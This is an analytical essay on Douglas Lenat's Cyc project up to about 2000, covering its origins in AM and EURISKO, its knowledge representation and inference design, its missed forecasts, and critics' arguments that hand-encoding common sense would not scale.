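# The Cyc project's record around 2000 as evidence about hand-built general intelligence

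## What Cyc was and how it worked

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its name comes from "encyclopedia". The project aimed to give a machine common sense knowledge, which nearly everyone has and seldom writes down, such as that a person must be awake to eat. Lenat had people write this knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time, and collect it in a knowledge base that a program could reason from. By about 2000 the knowledge base held over a million statements, and Cyc had not become generally intelligent. Lenat, the skeptics and the people then planning other routes to general intelligence explained that outcome quite differently.

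### Two programs that ran out of steam

Two programs that Lenat wrote to make discoveries led him to Cyc. The first, AM (Automated Mathematician), was his 1976 doctoral project. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. AM kept a list of tasks, scored each one by the reasons its heuristics gave for doing it, and always carried out the task with the highest score. For example, when a search found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added a task to generalise the concept, because a slightly looser definition might be more interesting. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM had no names for any of them. Lenat recognised the primes in its output and typed in the name.

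AM then ran out of discoveries. Hiltzik (2001), in a Los Angeles Times feature on Cyc, called this "intellectual exhaustion": AM fell back on rudimentary arithmetic and stopped with a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). Each interesting discovery had drawn on roughly 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to roughly 24 discoveries. If there are H heuristics and D discoveries, the number of pairings is 24 × D counted by discovery and 24 × H counted by heuristic, so D is about equal to H. A few hundred heuristics therefore produce a few hundred discoveries, and AM could not write more heuristics.

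EURISKO, the successor, was supposed to have that means because it stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so that some heuristics could alter others or produce new ones. Its best-known success came in 1981, when it helped Lenat win a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with an odd fleet of 96 ships, 75 of which were slow, heavily armoured and of a single type. Lenat reviewed the results each morning and removed the heuristics he thought bad. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent. But EURISKO also became less productive over time, because it made new heuristics by applying heuristics about heuristics, and its supply of those was finite too.

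Lenat concluded that both programs knew too little, but others could not easily check this diagnosis. He never released the code of either program, and Ritchie and Hanna objected in 1984 that the published account of AM was too vague to show which parts of the program had produced its results.

Lenat reasoned that people who get stuck fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies from remote subjects. The project's first published plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), gives the example of a doctor who has run out of ideas and starts to think of the illness as a war. The analogy suggests containing the infection, or tolerating some small risk to learn how the enemy behaves. By this reasoning, a program can draw such analogies only if it already contains a great deal of knowledge about war and most other subjects.

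The same shortage seemed to explain a weakness of expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists in a narrow field. These systems were brittle, meaning they tended to fail absurdly just outside the cases their makers foresaw. Lenat's usual example, which he gave in WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1995, was the medical program MYCIN. Given a description of a rusted-out car, MYCIN would name the kind of meningitis the car most likely had. It lacked facts such as that inanimate objects don't get diseases, which *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 Cycorp paper, lists among the things people use without noticing.

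Lenat and his co-authors worked through a case by hand to show how more knowledge would help. An expert system contains the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to a human reader, who knows what doctors, patients and questions are. The program has only the labels, and the rule would work the same way if its terms were F083 and F002. The rule also fails whenever a patient lies, so its builders would have to list by hand the subjects on which patients lie. Cyc would instead make the person entering the rule say what kind of thing an interview question is, in this case a kind of querying. Querying involves communication and memory, and Cyc's entries for these state as preconditions that the hearer understands, the speaker wants to communicate, and the memory is accurate. Negating these preconditions gives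 the exceptions to the medical rule: the patient may have misunderstood the question, preferred not to give the true answer, or misremembered. Nobody would have to enter these exceptions specifically for medicine. The example is the clearest statement of what the knowledge was for, although it was an illustration from the project's early days and not a test of a working product.

It also raises the problem of grounding, which critics would press. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are supposed to mean. In the 1985 plan, a term got its content from its links to other terms; entries in the knowledge base were "nothing more than their set of interconnections". Opinions of Cyc differ partly over whether enough such links amount to grounding.

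### The plan

Lenat thought a program that lacked common sense could not acquire it by reading, because it would need common sense to understand the text. *CYC* (Lenat 1995) illustrates this with pairs of sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", the grammar stays the same but "they" refers to the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such cases, whereas anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators settles them at once. He saw the same problem in machine learning, since learning takes place "at the fringe of what one already knows".

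Lenat's plan had three steps. First, people would enter about a million statements of common sense by hand. Cyc would then learn mostly by reading, which Lenat expected to begin in the mid-1990s. He compared this change to priming a knowledge pump, because a pump brings up water by itself once someone has poured some in. In the last step, Cyc would do experiments of its own. Lenat told the journalist Clive Thompson that this would be the only way for Cyc to learn more once it had read everything there was to read and talked to everyone willing to teach it. Thompson reported this in *The Know-It-All Machine*, a 2001 cover story in the magazine Lingua Franca, part of which Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reprints.

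Lenat and colleagues initially planned to enter articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia into Cyc. They would start with about 400, chosen to be as unlike one another as possible, and then bring in 10 to 50 people to add about 30,000 more. They expected the larger batch to go quickly because each new article would resemble one already in the system. For example, a person entering the article on Britannia metal would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed.

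For each fact in an article, the team also wrote down what a reader must know to understand it, and for each pair of neighbouring sentences, what a reader fills in between them. The first article they tried was on coke, the fuel, which the encyclopedia described as a hard, gray, porous substance left when bituminous coal is heated without air and used to extract metals from ore. They found that the article left out a good deal, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that fuels form a class because of what they do and may look nothing alike, and that heating starts at one time and stops at another. The team had not expected so much of the missing knowledge to be about economics. The article never mentions why anyone would turn coal into coke, because its readers take it for granted that people run industrial processes to get something worth more than what they put in. In the team's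 experience, tracing the further facts needed to explain each of these soon led to simple ones about motives, money and everyday physics, rather than continuing without end.

In 1985 the team expected to collect this background along the way, most of it during the first few hundred articles. Five years later, collecting it had become the main goal. In their 1990 mid-term report, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the change as a move from the black ink on the page to the white space around it. An encyclopedia is a poor source of common sense because its writers leave out whatever they can count on the reader to know. Thompson gives a pair of test sentences from the early work: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." The reader has to know already what death is, that the two men had been at war, and why a general might grieve for an enemy.

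Industry funded Cyc at first. Lenat started the project in Austin, Texas, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan's state-backed "fifth generation" computer project. The philosopher Jack Copeland's *CYC* (1997) gives the initial budget as 50 million US dollars. In January 1995 the work moved to a new company, Cycorp, headed by Lenat. Stanford Magazine put the total by March 2002 at 60 million dollars and 600 person-years, so either the consortium spent well under the budget Copeland reports or the two figures count different things. In 1994 the knowledge base held about a million hand-written statements on about 100,000 concepts. Press accounts from 2001 and 2002 gave about 1.5 million statements.

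### The system in the 1990s

An assertion in Cyc is a single statement in the knowledge base, either a particular fact or a general rule. The concepts that assertions use, and the relations among those concepts, make up Cyc's ontology. The ontology ranges from very broad concepts such as Thing and Event at the top to particular people, substances and places at the bottom.

People write Cyc's assertions in a language called CycL. It originally used frames, which were in effect forms with slots to fill in for each concept. The frame for coke, for example, had a colour slot containing "gray". Frames proved awkward for many ordinary statements. A slot relates two things, but "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three. Statements about beliefs and about other statements were no easier. By the 1990s CycL had become a version of predicate logic, the standard formal language of "all",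 "some", "and" and "not", with additions for such cases.

The usual measure of progress was the number of assertions, which Lenat himself called "a red herring". Cyc had about a thousand occupations in its ontology. One general assertion stated that two occupations are probably independent of each other unless one is a special case of the other, and a thousand more assertions placed surgeons under doctors, masons under builders and so on. Together these made a million assertions of the form "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A knowledge base can therefore cover more with few new assertions, and writing out what it already implied raises the count without extending its coverage.

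Most common sense is usually but not always true. For example, you can see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The builders at first gave each assertion a number to express how certain it was, but they stopped because nobody knew the right numbers. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, small differences in the decimals would have decided which rule prevailed. Cyc came to treat each assertion as true by default, until something counted against it. Another assertion could state that one assertion was less likely than another. To answer a question, the system gathered the arguments for and against each candidate answer and compared them.

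Other conflicts arise because assertions hold in some settings but not in others. For example, you cannot see anybody's nose in total darkness, and vampires exist in some stories. Cyc handles these conflicts with microtheories, named contexts whose assertions must be consistent with one another but may contradict those of other contexts. In 1995 Lenat counted hundreds of them, for settings such as weddings, camping trips, driving and office life. Each rests on assumptions, for instance that there is enough light and that people are awake and healthy. When the system carries an assertion from one microtheory to another, it must also bring along the assumptions that the two do not share. Microtheories also let the builders put off some very old questions, such as which theory of time is correct. They wrote several partial theories of time, each good for common cases, and kept each in its own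 microtheory.

An inference engine derives answers from all this. Machines reason slowly in a language that lets people say nearly anything, so Cyc used two separate levels. People wrote assertions in CycL on what Lenat called the epistemological level, which holds the system's knowledge. An interface translated them into other forms on the heuristic level, which governs how the system reasons, and specialised modules worked on them there. For example, a module for categories that exclude each other can have the useful consequences of exclusion already available, while a general logic program would work them out from the definition each time. Lenat recalled in 2022 that there had been two such special representations in 1986 and twenty by 1990, each with its own engine. This design gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will find every conclusion that follows from what it holds,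 so Cyc could fail to produce an answer that its knowledge base implied.

### One derivation and one failure

Cycorp's staff later published an example that shows the machinery at work. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, described in CycL how Martin Luther burned a papal document at Wittenberg in 1520. Slightly shortened, the part that matters here is this:

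```
(isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)
(genls SocialGathering Event)
(genls Event Situation)
(disjointWith Situation SpatialThing)
```

The relation `isa` places an individual in a collection, so the first line makes this burning a social gathering. The relation `genls` places one collection inside another: all social gatherings are events, and all events are situations. (In Cyc itself there are further collections between social gatherings and events.) The last line states that no situation is a spatial thing. Only the first line is about Luther. The rest were in the knowledge base already, along with a rule that passes membership up the hierarchy:

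```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X ?NARROW)
       (genls ?NARROW ?WIDE))
  (isa ?X ?WIDE))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. Suppose someone asks whether the burning is a spatial thing, something one might measure with a ruler. The engine substitutes BurningOfPapalBull for ?X, SocialGathering for ?NARROW and Event for ?WIDE, which gives a new assertion, that the burning is an event. It applies the rule again with Event and Situation and concludes that the burning is a situation. Since situations and spatial things have no members in common, the answer is no. Nobody had to enter that answer, and the same few general assertions give it for every wedding or election that anyone adds later. This is why Lenat could hope that a million assertions would be enough to answer a much larger number of questions.

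Without the second line, the derivation stops at its first step and Cyc gives no answer, which is a nuisance but does no harm. A missing exception is worse, because it can lead Cyc to give a false answer. In *The Know-It-All Machine*, Thompson describes Cyc concluding that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Cyc had a correct assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and it applied the same principle to the statue. An assertion that a statue remains a statue only while it more or less keeps its shape would have blocked the conclusion, but nobody had thought to enter one. This is a single anecdote retold by a journalist, but it fits Cyc's design, in which assertions hold by default and a wrong conclusion can stand because an exception is missing.

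The Luther example avoids a similar error because someone anticipated it. It distinguishes the text of the papal document from the copy that was burned, expressly to keep Cyc from inferring that the text itself had been destroyed. One assertion would fix the statue example too, but neither case shows how many other such assertions were still missing.

### Two senses of "hand-built"

Critics and defenders both describe Cyc as built by hand, which can mean two things. One is hand-entered knowledge, which people write into a system item by item. Cyc's million assertions are the clearest example. The other is hand-designed architecture, where people plan the system's mechanisms for learning and thinking, whatever the source of its content. In Cyc, these mechanisms included CycL, the microtheories, the weighing of arguments and the specialised inference modules. Cyc's record is hard to interpret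 because it had both. AM shows that a system can have a hand-designed architecture without most of its knowledge being entered by hand. Lenat designed its mechanisms, down to the scoring of tasks, but AM produced most of the concepts it ended up with.

The distinction matters for judging other plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can. The term spread only after 2000, and earlier writings on Cyc use other words for much the same goal; Lenat wrote in 1995 of "a general artificial intelligence". Some people pursuing the goal around 2000 had in mind a seed AI, a program designed to understand and improve its own design until it far exceeds its first version. Such a program would depend heavily on hand-designed architecture but might need little hand-entered knowledge. Cyc's failure is therefore hardly evidence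 against seed AI if Cyc fell short because people cannot type in enough facts, but the people planning a seed AI had the same problem to solve if it fell short because its designers did not know what mechanisms a mind requires.

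## Lenat's case that Cyc needed more knowledge

Cyc's record up to 2000 counts against its method only if the project was already large enough that the method should have worked. Lenat thought it was not, and *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* gives his reasons most fully. He wrote the paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build the first expert systems. They presented it in 1987 and published a longer version in 1991.

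### Knowledge as the source of competence

Lenat and Feigenbaum's first claim, which they called the Knowledge Principle, was that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. Only a small part of this knowledge carries over to other tasks. Their main evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory measurements. The formula C20H43N has 42,867,912 possible arrangements of atoms within the limits of three-dimensional space. The rules of valence cut these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. When the team added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, one candidate remained, and the program's search method hardly mattered. The example slightly overstates the value of knowledge,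 because the last step added a new kind of measurement as well as new rules. Even so, without the chemists' rules, Dendral would have needed a brute-force search that no computer of the time could have done.

The Knowledge Principle on its own favours narrow programs. Many practical tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules bring a program up to the level of an ordinary practitioner, and further rules mostly cover rare cases. To explain why such programs were brittle, Lenat and Feigenbaum developed Lenat's earlier reasoning into the Breadth Hypothesis. It holds that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often depends on general knowledge and remote analogies. They imagined an expert system that schedules machines in a factory, where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still mill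 large parts but that a small part might fall through. The expert system cannot adapt because it has only one simplified description of the machine, which doesn't mention plates or holes. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for breadth than for knowledge, and said this was why they didn't call it a principle too.

Alongside the Knowledge Principle, they hypothesized that "no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure is required for intelligent behavior". They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for missing knowledge to be the bottleneck, and that a strategy for choosing among these methods is itself knowledge that people can write down. They pointed out that MYCIN and R1, a program that configured computer orders, reasoned very simply, by working exhaustively through chains of rules. They were impatient with colleagues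 who hoped to find "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought".

Lenat's reading of Cyc's record depends heavily on this hypothesis about control, for which there was little evidence. MYCIN and R1 show that simple reasoning can be enough when all the rules concern one subject, but not that it would be enough for a million statements about everything. Lenat and Feigenbaum also put off one hard problem, how a program would find the relevant analogy among so many concepts. They proposed to wait until a large knowledge base was finding analogies by slow search, and then ask what people know that lets them search less.

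### Why slow progress was to be expected

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs do not keep going until they become generally intelligent. He answered that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows. Part of this idea came from Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor and one of the founders of AI research. Lenat and his co-authors had summarised Minsky in 1985 as saying that people seldom learn what a thing is from scratch, but instead learn which familiar thing it resembles and note the exceptions. A child who asks "Will that Volkswagen grow up to be a big car?" is learning in this way but has missed an exception. A program that knows very little has few familiar things to compare a new one with.

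In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about 1986, Lenat used simple arithmetic to make the same point about analogies. Nine concepts form 36 pairs, and the chance that any of these gives a new and useful analogy is negligible. In general, n concepts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 115 concepts that AM started with form 6,555 pairs, and a million concepts form about 500 billion. If a tiny fixed share of pairs is useful, the number of useful analogies grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. But the share may not stay fixed, and the program must also find the useful pairs among far more useless ones.

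Reading has a similar threshold. Lenat and Feigenbaum used the lead story in the Wall Street Journal of 7 April 1987, about a lawsuit between two oil companies, as an example. Within two sentences, Texaco had "lost" a ruling in a "battle", and the Supreme Court had "dismantled" its protection against a "crippling" bond and was "pushing" it to the "brink" of bankruptcy. People follow this easily because they know something about fights, injuries and cliff edges. A program without that knowledge would need someone to explain nearly every phrase, and that person could enter the facts directly in less time.

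Lenat and Feigenbaum drew three curves to show how fast a system could gain knowledge by different methods, depending on how much it already knew. Hand entry proceeds at a roughly constant rate. Learning from text and conversation is very slow at first but overtakes hand entry once the system is fluent. It stops at the frontier of human knowledge, where nobody can tell the system anything new. Learning by discovery keeps speeding up as the system knows more, but AM and EURISKO knew so little that their part of the curve was practically flat. The curves were sketches of what the two men expected and were not based on measurements. If they are roughly right, though, a project like Cyc should go through years of hand entry with little sign of independent learning before the curves cross.

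Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that even infants, who seem to learn a great deal from nothing, start with a lot built in. They said evolution has fitted newborn brains to learn the simple facts worth learning and tuned the senses to pick out edges, shapes and motion. In 1989 Lenat described building on this as a real alternative to Cyc. Researchers would work out everything that nature has wired into a newborn, put it in a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He and Feigenbaum thought that understanding what infants start with was probably beyond twentieth-century science. They saw writing the knowledge down as the approach people could take at once.

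If a system learns little until it passes a certain size, its builders can always explain poor results by saying that it is still too small. The Cyc team allowed for this in its 1985 plan, writing that if connecting Cyc to other AI programs failed to improve them, "we may have to wait until the CYC program approaches its final size". The claim can be tested only if someone states the threshold in advance.

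### How much knowledge would be enough

Lenat and Feigenbaum put all of common sense at about a million frames, one for each concept, and cited three recent estimates that they called independent. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article, which gives 900,000. The Japanese Electronic Dictionary Research project (EDR) counted one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of "a few languages". Minsky assumed that a person forms four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours up to the age of 21.

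Each of these figures depends on a multiplier that could easily have been different:

- **The Cyc estimate.** The 1985 plan expected about 10,000 frames from the first 400 articles, or 25 per article. The team had picked those articles for their variety, and it guessed that the number of new common sense frames would later fall from dozens per article to one for every ten articles. Applying a rate of 30 to the whole encyclopedia therefore probably gives too high a total.
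- **The EDR estimate.** It reaches a million only with five languages, and it counts "dog" and its Japanese equivalent separately. A single language gives 200,000.
- **Minsky's estimate.** There are about 184,000 hours in 21 years, including those spent asleep. Sixteen waking hours a day would give about 490,000 memories.

The estimates were not very independent either. Lenat and Feigenbaum credited many of the paper's ideas to a series of meetings that included Minsky and Alan Kay, a computer scientist then at Apple. Lenat had also consulted both men before starting Cyc, as Thompson reported in the profile that Afflictor excerpts. Only EDR's figure came from outside this group. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mentioned that counting neurons and synapses, or counting the pixels in mental images, gave much larger numbers. They had a fair reason to set these methods aside, since nobody knew how the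 brain stores memories or whether mental images are real, but doing so left them with only the estimates that agreed.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a system could manage with 20 to 50 percent of the million concepts. If a speaker explains something by analogy with a concept picked from anywhere in common sense, a listener who knows 30 percent of all concepts will recognise that concept about 30 percent of the time. They judged that roughly this much was necessary for communication to work. The calculation assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over all concepts. They said they had no data on that and would have to build the knowledge base to find out.

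Minsky continued to support Cyc long after these meetings. He told Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, that Lenat was one of five people he could expect to understand an idea of his and see what was wrong with it. Minsky later called AI research "brain-dead" but singled out Cyc as an exception, as Mark Baard reported in 2003. His reasons were largely Lenat's: machines lacked common sense, and a learner needs a great deal of knowledge to build on. This was weighty support for the goal and for Lenat as the person to pursue it, but it is weaker evidence that Cyc was on course, because Minsky himself had supplied part of the theory and one of the three size estimates.

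### The forecasts

From the beginning, Lenat forecast dates for Cyc's progress. In the table, the 1990 forecast comes from his mid-term report with Guha, and the 1991 forecast comes from an article by the journalist Paul Wallich. The last row comes from Thompson's profile and a 2002 article by the journalist Gary Anthes.

| Year | Source | Amount of knowledge | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
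| 1985 | Lenat and co-authors | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 1993 |
| About 1986 | Lenat | Half a million things every child knows | After a decade of work, then a return to research on learning |
| 1987 | Lenat and Feigenbaum | Under a million frames | About a decade of hand entry, then about a decade of learning from language |
| 1989 | Lenat | About 50 million entries, up from half a million | End of 1994 |
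| 1990 | Lenat and Guha | Enough to prime the pump | 1995 |
| 1991 | Wallich | About 10 million facts | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | Lenat | A million assertions, already entered | "Moving toward the transition point"; high hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001–02 | Thompson; Anthes | 10 million assertions, then 100 million | 2002, then 2007 |

Lenat made his most specific forecast in 1989. He expected the knowledge base to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994. Around then, he predicted, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts than to keep entering knowledge by hand. He meant this schedule seriously, though he was joking when he gave an exact date for the crossover, 1 September 1994, ten years after the project began.

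By 2001 this forecast had failed. Cyc held about a million assertions in 1994, not 50 million, and Hiltzik reported 1.4 million in June 2001. The comparison is rough, because the "entries" of 1989 belonged to an earlier version of the system and may not match later assertions one for one. The crossover, which does not depend on the counting method, had not happened either. Hiltzik found a staff of 65, including about 20 philosophers. One of them, the metaphysician Charles Klein, spent his days typing assertions into the database and answering Cyc's requests for clarification.

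The 1987 forecast was more accurate about money. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected the knowledge base to take about 50 million dollars, two person-centuries and a decade. Hiltzik's figures for 2001 were 50 million dollars and 500 person-years, after 17 years. The work had taken two and a half times as much labour as forecast, and Cyc still was not learning mainly by reading. Nobody can fairly judge the 1985 schedule for the encyclopedia, because the team changed its goal from the articles to the knowledge that readers bring to them.

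Lenat's changes of unit make it harder to tell how far his target moved. A frame could hold many facts about one concept, so the million frames of 1987 and the "tens of millions of facts" he wanted in 1989 may describe the same amount of knowledge. The 1995 paper is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. In it, Lenat recalled that the plan had been to get Cyc started with a million hand-written axioms, about the number it had by 1995. In 1989 he had expected to need about 50 times as many entries. By 2001 he was aiming for 100 million, as the amount a typical person knows. Matching a typical person's knowledge is a more demanding milestone than being ready to read, but in 1987 he had thought that a million frames covered "about all that people know".

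In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc had been delayed because its builders needed to change its language and find workable ways to handle time, space, belief and contradiction. He also gave a good reason to treat the number of assertions with caution. The builders had tried to write few of them, since one general assertion could replace many specific ones. Lenat himself, however, had used such numbers to predict when Cyc would be ready.

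The number of concepts in Cyc gives Lenat a better defence. In 1995 it had about 100,000, a tenth of the million that Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated and half the lowest share they thought sufficient. By that standard, which they had published eight years earlier, Cyc's failure to learn by reading was no evidence against the theory. This is probably the strongest case that the method was sound and the work unfinished. But the 100,000 excludes concepts that Cyc could build from others, such as liquid nitrogen from "nitrogen" and a function for liquid forms, and the share they thought sufficient was itself a guess. Lenat also did not use this defence in 1995, when he wrote that Cyc was reaching "closure" and, in a second essay, described general artificial intelligence as "in sight".

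Lenat was more cautious about the project's overall chances. Thompson reported that Lenat had originally given it a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. In a profile titled *Doug Lenat*, Lenat spoke of taking a "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". Failure at such low odds would not prove that the method was bad. But the 1989 forecast gave no such odds and no hint that Lenat might think the schedule unlikely. Supporters could point to results rather than dates as evidence of progress. The economist Robin Hanson (2001), for example, answered doubts about Cyc by citing its performance in a 1998 Pentagon test.

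### Opening Cyc to the public

In 2001 Lenat planned to speed up Cyc's growth by letting the public add knowledge. Cycorp would release part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc, which people could browse on a website or build into their own software. Hiltzik reported that the full version, available to businesses for a fee, was about 20 times as large. Users could submit new facts and concepts, and a technical board would review them. Lenat drew Thompson a graph of the growth he expected. It showed Cyc's knowledge rising gently from 1985 to 2000, while the staff did what he called "brain surgery", and then shooting up from 2001 as thousands or even millions of people joined in. After perhaps ten more years, the curve levelled off at the limit of what people could teach Cyc.

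The graph has much the same shape as the one Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind in 1987, but the growth has a different cause. They expected Cyc to speed up once it knew enough to learn by itself. In the 2001 plan, the first steep rise would come from having far more people enter knowledge. Volunteers might have helped Cyc reach the learning threshold sooner, which would have been a sensible use of them, but a rise that came from their work would not have shown that Cyc could learn by itself.

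The targets also required much faster growth. Cyc had gained an average of about 80,000 assertions a year over 17 years. To reach 10 million in 2002, it would have had to gain more than 8 million in about a year, roughly a hundred times the old rate. If the board had reviewed every contribution, it would have had to handle more than 20,000 a day. Reaching 100 million by 2007 would then have required another 18 million a year.

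Later reports show how these forecasts turned out. In *OpenCyc 1.0 Stutters Out of the Gates* (2006), the Slashdot contributor moterizer noted that version 1.0 had appeared the previous month, five years behind schedule. David Auerbach wrote in a later article, excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, that Cyc had 5 million assertions after more than 25 years of work. Lenat still estimated that it would need 100 million to reason like a human.

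## The skeptics' case that hand-encoding would not scale

Years before Lenat's dates had passed, critics argued that writing common sense down by hand would not scale. This objection covers three different claims. The first is that there is too much to enter, or that each piece takes too much thought, for any team to finish. The second is that each addition makes the knowledge base harder to keep consistent and to reason with, so Cyc would run into more trouble as it grew. The third is that common sense does not consist of statements, so no number of them would be enough.

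More staff or many volunteers would ease a shortage of labour, but they would worsen problems of consistency and inference, and they would make no difference if common sense does not consist of statements.

Most of the critics held more than one of these views. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, and Copeland both thought Lenat had badly underestimated the labour, especially that of deciding what to write. Copeland also expected mistakes to do more harm as Cyc grew. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) agreed that growth would cause problems, but he mainly argued that common sense is a skill. Smith's argument that meaning depends on use and situation supports a similar conclusion. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made a narrower criticism of the idea that thinking is mostly deduction.

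### Thinking as deduction

McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) drew attention partly because he had spent years on the approach he was criticising. He aimed it at the "logicists", a school led by John McCarthy of Stanford, who wanted to write down in logic what people know before writing programs to use it. Lenat's team was carrying out a version of this plan on a very large scale with Cyc, although Cyc was not McDermott's target.

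Someone who writes down what people know about liquids, without a program that uses it, must know what the statements imply in order to judge them. Logic defines this exactly as whatever must be true if the statements are true. But this definition is useful only if a large part of ordinary thinking consists of drawing such conclusions, and McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup may infer that somebody probably drank the soda, but this is not a deduction, since the soda could have spilled. McDermott also argued that people do not prove that a plan will work before they act on it.

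Logicists' reply was non-monotonic logic, in which a conclusion stands until a new fact overturns it. Cyc's assertions, true by default, work this way. But in 1986 McDermott and Steve Hanks had found a case that such logics handled badly, the Yale Shooting Problem. In Copeland's version, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots a woman called Freda in the head. The program's defaults are that loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. If it applies the default about guns first, the gun is still loaded and Freda dies. If it applies the default about people first, Freda is still alive, so the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Each account breaks one default, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between them.

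McCarthy was unimpressed by McDermott's critique. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he wrote that his group already had two formalisms that got Freda's case right, and that solving it had taken a few months. He expected anyone who designed a rival language for common sense to end up reintroducing most of logic. In *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, he adds that the real issue is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, whether or not they have to be deductions.

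McCarthy also conceded in October 1986, when Lenat's team had been at work for two years, that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know in a form that did not depend on how it would be used. He said this was because nobody had a general enough formalism, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. This concession matters more for Cyc than his defence does. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued the following year that researchers already understood reasoning well enough for missing knowledge to be the bottleneck, whereas McCarthy, the leading advocate of logic in AI, thought that a basic tool for recording the knowledge was missing too.

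Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. He pointed out that most of the conclusions a reasoner could validly draw are a waste of time, and that the reasoner's wants determine which ones are worth drawing. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be "either intelligent or stupid". Doyle still thought it worth writing things down before programming, as long as people wrote down preferences and plans as well as facts. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had been too gentle. They compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning.

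The general objection to deduction applies less to Cyc than to McCarthy's school. By the 1990s Cyc answered questions by comparing arguments for and against, which is closer than proof to how people reason about the empty cup. Lenat and Feigenbaum could also accept Doyle's point, because they regarded a strategy for choosing among inferences as one more kind of knowledge to enter. The shooting problem was harder to dismiss, because a system with many defaults constantly has to choose between them.

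### What each new assertion does to the others

Guha proposed a way for Cyc to choose between competing accounts of events. The knowledge base labelled some of its implications "causal", including the statement that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills that person. Cyc would count the changes in each account that no causal statement explained, and choose the account with fewer. A causal statement explains Freda's death but none explains the gun becoming unloaded, so Cyc concludes that she is dead.

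Copeland noticed that this works only while Cyc contains little information about guns. Once someone adds the fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun, both accounts have an explanation and the tie returns. Guha had relied on the story mentioning a shot but not the removal of bullets. By Copeland's account, however, his method checked only whether Cyc had a suitable causal statement, not whether the cause had occurred. This is the most precise argument any critic gave that Cyc's problems would grow with its size, because adding a true and ordinary fact turns a right answer into no answer.

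The causal label also had a more basic fault. Cyc attached it to an ordinary logical implication, which counts as true whenever its second half is true. Copeland imagined a french fry that Freddie has squashed with a fork. Since the fry is squashed, the implication "if Dan's foot comes down on the fry, the fry squashes" is true. A foot is also the kind of thing that can squash a fry, so nothing in Cyc's account of causation prevents someone from labelling the implication causal. A system that reasons backwards from the squashed fry could then conclude that Dan squashed it. Copeland objected that the builders had supplied a name for causation without explaining what a person knows when they know that one thing caused another.

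Copeland found similar haste in the ontology, which had occupied most of the project's first five years. Lenat and Guha defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold is the set of all nuggets, rings, gold teeth and so on. They also held, as mathematicians do, that sets exist timelessly. A program built on both assumptions could conclude that einsteinium, an artificial element that did not exist before the twentieth century, had always existed. Copeland also imagined all the gold in the universe vanishing except for his own gold teeth. Under the definition, the substance gold would then be the set of those teeth.

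Copeland granted that such errors would matter little while the knowledge base was small, but he expected them to disrupt it as it grew. He had no example of Cyc going wrong in this way. Smith made the related point that Lenat proposed to "accomplish what others spend lives on" in a fairly short time. Lenat and Guha wrote in 1990 that only about 20 percent of the remaining effort needed to go into fundamentals, and the rest would go into entering knowledge.

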